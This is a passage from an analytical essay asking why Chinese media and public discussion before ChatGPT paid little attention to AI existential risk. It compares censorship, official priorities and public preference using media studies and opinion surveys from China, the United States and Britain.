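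The authorities can also make a subject less prominent without banning it. In almost a third of the 2017 orders that Cook analysed, they told editors to play down a story. One order, about abuse at a Shanghai daycare centre, required websites to move the news from their front pages to beyond the third page. News apps had to put stories about Xi Jinping at the top of every user's feed.

Orders to move a story off the front page cannot explain the low shares that researchers found by counting texts, because the story stays online and a study that weights every article equally still counts it. Such orders could mean that few people read about existential risk even if authors often wrote about it, but only readership figures would show this. A large volume of cheerful business news could lower the shares, but much of that news came from companies with products to sell and would have lowered them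 even if the censors had done nothing.

### Signs from later years

Reports published after 2022 give the censorship explanation some support, but most of their evidence concerns other subjects. In The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), Vivian Wang asked why Chinese people were so much more optimistic about AI than Americans. She suggested that officials who promote AI as an economic engine "may also be silencing" pessimists, and noted that censors had removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. Her other explanations were useful and mostly free products, official encouragement and decades of rapid progress. Crashes are recent events with victims and a company to blame, so censors who delete posts about them may be protecting an industry or heading off public anger. Neither motive requires them to delete an essay on superintelligence.

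Confino (2023), in *China's fears over the economy and its Gen Z 'lying flat'*, reported on a December 2023 campaign by the internet regulator against pessimistic posts. Predictions of human extinction are pessimistic, but the campaign grew out of worries about the economy and about discouraged young people. It also began a year after ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot explain what people wrote before ChatGPT.

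Criticism of the AI boom itself has continued to appear. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Chinese experts complain about wasteful competition between provinces. It quotes the magazine *China Newsweek*, for example, as saying that no locality wanted to miss the opportunity of the AI industry.

In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) studied 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly promoted compliance with regulations, while ordinary users wrote with satire, outrage and anxiety about misinformation, plagiarism and creative work. Posts that raised "existential or justice-oriented concerns" received up to 7.3 times as much engagement as those in line with official policy. This suggests that people could discuss existential risk and that others wanted to read about it.

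The difference in engagement may partly reflect who was posting. Zhang also reports that "Gold V" accounts, which belong to popular individuals, averaged 117.95 likes per post, 7.3 times the average of 16.09 for "Blue V" accounts, which belong to organisations. A celebrity will usually get more likes than a government office, whatever either of them writes. "Existential" concerns could also include anxiety about the meaning of human work, and because they are combined with concerns about justice, it is impossible to tell how many posts were about extinction.

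More specific evidence comes from AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, based on more than 60 pieces in mainland Chinese media about four Western essays on advanced AI, including "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. The Chinese summaries conveyed the warnings credibly and with urgency, but they often left out control by the Communist Party and competition between China and the United States. If writers before 2023 were cautious in the same way, self-censorship would have reduced talk of the rivalry that supposedly drew attention away from existential risk.

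## Whether ordinary public preference explains the pattern

Chinese people may have said little about extinction because other subjects mattered more to them. If so, business, jobs and privacy should also have received more attention than extinction in countries where no ruling party instructs editors. Studies of the United States and Britain before ChatGPT largely found that they did. But American journalists seem to have given dangerous machines more space than Chinese party media did, so public preference probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

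### What American newspapers wrote about

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed 399 articles that five newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. Three graduate students coded each article's topics and the risks and benefits it mentioned. The researchers searched for "artificial intelligence", not "AI ethics", so the Chinese study closest to theirs is the one of WeChat and People's Daily Online.

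Of the articles, 143 (36%) were mainly about business and the economy, 96 (24%) about science and technology, 34 (8.5%) about threats and 25 (6%) about ethics. The risks that journalists mentioned most often were the technology's own shortcomings, job loss and privacy. Job loss and privacy, two of the three subjects in the common claim about China, were thus among the leading worries in American newspapers too. Journalists were vaguer about threats to human existence than about jobs or privacy.

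The 8.5% of American newspaper articles that were mainly about threats still suggests a difference from China. Zeng and colleagues' topic model would probably have detected a subject that dominated one article in twelve, yet they found no prevalent socio-ethical topic on People's Daily Online. The comparison is rough, because Chuan and colleagues counted whole articles by hand and their "threats" may include dangers other than extinction. But the party's site probably wrote less about AI as a threat than American newspapers did, and its readers' tastes are not the obvious reason.

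Fast and Horvitz (2016) covered a longer period in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. From more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016, they extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked the hopes and concerns in it, and a concern counted if at least one worker marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on military uses of AI, 81% of the labels were correct. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

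Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Loss of control (the researchers' example was Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films) came up only 231 times in thirty years, or in less than 3% of the paragraphs. The true share is somewhat higher because some of the paragraphs counted were about robots and had nothing to do with AI.

However, the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI from 2010 to 2015. Worry about jobs also rose sharply in recent years. An article could count towards both concerns, so one share could grow without shrinking the other. The growth of both is evidence against the idea that talk of jobs crowds out talk of losing control, at least in the United States.

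Fast and Horvitz also trained software on the labelled paragraphs and applied it to posts about AI on Reddit, an online forum, from 2010 to 2015. Concern about loss of control followed a similar trend there to the one in the newspaper. Reddit users choose their own subjects, so they are more like Zhihu users than newspaper journalists are, though many were probably reacting to the news.

News about AI in general began to increase in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz do not know why, but they mention a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California of a panel of AI scientists that Horvitz co-chaired. Another of their examples from that year describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. American journalists could report on extreme risks because prominent American scientists were discussing them. According to Sheehan, a few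 prominent Chinese scientists began to discuss such risks publicly only around 2020. Chinese readers might have been just as interested in 2010 if their newspapers had had a similar story to report.

The American categories do not match the Chinese ones. Fast and Horvitz had no category for privacy or for rivalry with another country. They also put articles about machines replacing or killing humans under a separate heading, the "negative singularity", so their figures for loss of control leave out some talk of extinction. Mao and Shi-Kupfer combined extinction with loneliness and the loss of human compassion in nursing. Both sets of studies can be used to rank concerns within a country, but subtracting a Chinese percentage from an American one would be meaningless.

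A smaller American study, *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), found that most stories in three newspapers and on a cable news network were positive, but that the two most common frames were "social progress" and "Pandora's box", the idea of science running out of control. The second frame is much broader than existential risk, and would include an article about the unforeseen effects of deepfakes. Still, this result makes it harder to argue that Americans rarely encountered the idea of uncontrollable technology.

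### The part that companies played

Companies everywhere want publicity, so similar coverage in different countries does not prove that readers wanted the same things. J. Scott Brennen and his colleagues examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

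According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, industry supplied 33% of the different sources in the coverage it examined, almost twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles. He had often warned that AI could destroy humanity, but he also ran well-known companies, so the figure does not measure interest in extinction.

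British editors had no State Council plan to follow, yet much of their coverage was also about business. This weakens the case that official priorities alone made Chinese coverage so commercial. It also weakens the public-preference explanation, because a newspaper may print a company's announcement to save money rather than to satisfy its readers. Brennen pointed out that media companies had been cutting specialist reporting on science and technology.

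Chinese and British coverage of AI clearly differ in the role of government. Political bodies shared the dominant role with companies in the Chinese articles that Zeng and colleagues studied, while British journalists seldom relied on government sources. A public taste for business news, which both countries could share, would not explain why officials were so prominent in the Chinese coverage.

Interest in international competition was not unique to China either. Right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. *Negotiating AI(s) futures* (Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, 2025) draws on interviews with 40 specialists in the United States, Germany and China. The Americans described a race for global dominance, the Germans described a race for sovereignty, and the Chinese specialists talked about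 national competition with both pride and concern that China was "stumbling". Only ten of the interviews took place in China, and none were with journalists, who advised the researchers but declined to be interviewed.

### What British people feared

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people on a British market research panel and weighted the answers to represent the population. Those who had heard of AI considered eight possible effects of it, four hopeful and four frightening. They said whether they had come across each idea, and used ten-point scales to rate how they felt about it and how likely it was. Four of the eight are relevant here:

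| Possible effect of AI | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life becomes easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Machines replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Computers become more powerful than humans | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |

As the public-preference explanation predicts, the more familiar danger, replacement, caused more concern than computers becoming more powerful than humans, but by only six percentage points. The question about replacement also combined jobs with friendship, which the researchers regretted, so fear of unemployment by itself may have been no greater than fear of powerful machines. The list did not include privacy, rivalry between countries or extinction.

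Before showing respondents the list, Cave and colleagues asked them to describe AI as they would to a friend. 7.7% expressed anxiety, often with a single word such as "scary" or "creepy". Others mentioned robots or computers that could think. Nearly half of the British respondents were worried about powerful machines when asked about them, but few mentioned any fear of AI unprompted.

The same gap between belief and salience probably existed in China, where 68.41% of respondents in the 2021 strong-AI survey answered yes to a direct question about existential risk. Fear of the authorities doesn't plausibly explain the gap in Britain, so a similar gap in China is not by itself a sign of self-censorship.

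Among respondents with higher incomes and more education, 47.1% had heard the idea of computers becoming more powerful than humans, compared with 38.7% of the rest. If the same was true in China, WeChat essays and Zhihu answers, which mostly came from educated people, would overstate how familiar ordinary Chinese people were with the idea.

In almost any country, many people express concern when a survey question names the danger. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* describes a British Science Association survey in which 36% of respondents saw robots and AI as a threat to humanity's future. That is about half the figure in the 2021 Chinese survey, but the two are not directly comparable because the British question covered robots and AI in general, while the Chinese one concerned only strong AI.

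### Whether Chinese people were unusually optimistic

The best-known comparison of Chinese and foreign opinion is the 2019 World Risk Poll, from the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019). *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) reports that the poll covered 154,195 people in 142 countries. Interviewers asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. The question described these machines as "often known as artificial intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020).

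Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot* reports that 9.4% of respondents in China expected mostly harm from AI, the lowest share of any country, compared with 47.7% in the United States and 51.8% in France. The Oxford Internet Institute puts the average for East Asia at 11%. That average can't show whether people in Japan and South Korea, where the media are freer, were as relaxed as people in China, because if it gives more weight to larger countries, China accounts for most of it.

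Jeffrey Ding objected to the conclusions some Americans drew from such figures. In ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, he responded to Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary who had contrasted Chinese optimism with the fears that films and books had instilled in Americans, while admitting that he had never been to China. Ding pointed out that the pollsters had left out Xinjiang and Tibet, which he estimated had about 5% of the population. About 20% of Chinese respondents had also answered "don't know", far more than in the United States. People in some countries are more willing to admit having no opinion, which can distort comparisons.

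These problems are real but too small to remove the gap. If everyone who answered "don't know" in China secretly expected harm, the Chinese figure would rise from 9.4% to 29.4%. Adding the missing 5%, and assuming that all of them expected harm too, gives:

0.95 × 29.4% + 5% ≈ 33%

Even this extreme case is well below the American 47.7%, but the American figure was unstable. In the 2021 poll, 34% of Americans expected mostly harm and 32% mostly help, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. Either many Americans changed their minds in two years, or they had no firm opinion, or a change in the poll affected the result.

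Ding also cited a poll by Gallup and Northeastern University in which 77% of Americans were positive about how AI would affect people's work and lives over the next ten years. Differences in wording probably explain why the World Risk Poll found Americans less positive. Otherwise, about a quarter of Americans must have been positive about AI while also expecting it to do mostly harm. "Robots that can think" sounds like science fiction, while AI that affects work and daily life could be a translation app. Ding's other example was facial recognition by private companies, which Chinese people accepted less readily than Americans did.

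Ding concluded that he did not know which public was more optimistic. Later evidence suggests that the Chinese public is, though the size of the gap is uncertain. In an Ipsos survey from January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents thought that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* notes that results for the United States and Britain vary between surveys and that many people have mixed feelings.

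Religion, and not only politics, could explain part of such a gap. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 32% of people who called religion important in their daily lives expected AI to mostly help, compared with 48% of those who did not. Religion is less important to most people in China than to most Americans.

General optimism does not show which dangers people thought about, because a respondent who feared unemployment and one who feared extinction would both have chosen "mostly harm". But people who expected little harm from AI had less reason to write about any danger, including job loss and invasions of privacy. The poll therefore fits the cheerful economic coverage on WeChat better than it fits the claim that Chinese people were preoccupied with jobs and privacy.

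Some people who did not fear AI were also unimpressed by it. Ding translated an article by a humour blogger with more than 30 million Weibo followers, which was viewed over 100,000 times on WeChat. Its title played on the Chinese term for AI to suggest that the machines were stupid. Its examples included a street camera that looked for lawbreakers and picked out a face in an advertisement on a bus, and a school's facial-recognition system that classified a dog as a stranger. State television used the same joke about stupid AI in a headline. People who laugh at such mistakes are unlikely to worry about superintelligence, and William Wang made much the same argument about speech recognition in 2015. This is a more specific reason for a lack of interest in extinction than national optimism, and it does not depend on the actions of censors or planners.

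### What students at two elite universities said in 2024

A later survey tests whether existential risk stayed a low priority after ChatGPT made powerful AI easier to imagine. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, recruited through online forums open only to current students. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

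The students ranked AI last among the possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked it last in a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. When Corvino and Li asked directly whether AI could eventually threaten the human race, 17.3% of the students agreed and 63.7% disagreed.

Yet when the students ranked the risks of AI by how much each concerned them, existential risk came third. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first and misinformation second, while political tension, inequality and bias came lower. The two rankings are compatible, because one compares how likely AI and nuclear war are to end humanity, and the other compares concern about extinction with concern about AI's other dangers.

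Existential risk came second when only first choices were counted. A risk ranks higher on first choices than on total score when a minority puts it at the top and many others put it near the bottom, which would also fit the 17.3% who agreed with the direct question. The reported list did not include unemployment, so the ranking cannot show how students would have compared extinction with losing a job.

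These students are hardly typical of the Chinese public, and some may have been cautious because they had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid. But more of them chose surveillance and privacy as their greatest concern than chose anything else, and state surveillance is a more sensitive subject than superintelligence, so it is hard to argue that fear made them play down extinction.

In April 2023, Zeng Yi's group at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (2023) surveyed 566 people about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Of these, 33% supported a pause of some kind, 30.6% opposed it and 29.5% thought it would not work. Supporters and opponents could explain their views in their own words. Supporters wrote about uncontrollable systems, threats to human existence and unemployment, while about one person cited competition between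 countries as a worry. Because the letter prompted these answers, they do not show how often people would have raised extreme risks without it.

### Whether the media made the preference

Opinion guidance may have shaped what people said they preferred. If cheerful coverage on television and WeChat made people optimistic, public preference would be part of the explanation based on official priorities, not an alternative to it.

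In November 2017, two researchers supported by a Fudan University project surveyed 738 internet users from 28 provinces and regions of mainland China to test whether media use was associated with attitudes to AI. Respondents reported how often they followed AI on television, in newspapers, on Weibo and on WeChat, and rated its benefits and risks on scales from 1 to 5. One risk item asked whether AI would challenge the continuity of human society, which comes close to existential risk. The average was 3.90 for benefits and 3.22 for risks, so respondents were more hopeful than worried but still saw some risk.

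People who followed AI on television or WeChat saw more benefits in it, and those who followed it in newspapers saw fewer. The researchers controlled for demographics, emotions and how relevant people thought AI was to their own lives. The associations that remained were small. An increase of one standard deviation in television use went with 0.18 standard deviations more perceived benefit. One standard deviation on the benefit scale was 0.56 points, so the difference was:

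0.18 × 0.56 ≈ 0.1 points on a five-point scale

Media use as a whole accounted for 3.7% of the variation in perceived benefits, and none of the four media had a significant association with perceived risk. People's expectations of whether AI would affect their own safety, life and work mattered much more. A one-standard-deviation increase in this personal relevance was associated with about 0.36 points more perceived risk.

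This is evidence against the idea that Chinese media made people less afraid of AI, though they may have made people more hopeful. The newspaper result is particularly hard to explain simply as propaganda, because Chinese newspapers were under political control too. The researchers suggested that newspapers encourage more critical thinking than television does, but people who were already sceptical may also have preferred newspapers.

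A survey of this kind compares people who follow AI closely in the media with people who do not, but both groups live in the same country. If friends, schools and advertisements spread optimistic coverage to nearly everyone, including people who rarely watch the news, the comparison will miss most of its effect. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since people who like AI may seek out programmes about it. The same difficulty exists where the media are freer. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that Americans who used more technology news were more likely to think of AI in terms of either social progress or Pandora's box.

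The Chinese survey also cannot show what people preferred before the State Council told officials to build a social consensus on AI, because it was conducted four months later, in November 2017. There is little earlier evidence, but the success of Tim Urban's essay on WeChat and the early science-fiction fears on Zhihu do not suggest that people were indifferent to extinction.

Chuan and colleagues found that the proportion of American newspaper articles dealing with threats from AI reached a new high in 2018, around the time such fears seem to have become less prominent on Zhihu. Their data end in September 2018, and the comparison is between newspaper articles and forum posts. Still, the contrast suggests that the change in China after 2017 had some cause besides a universal tendency to lose interest in distant dangers once people start using a technology.
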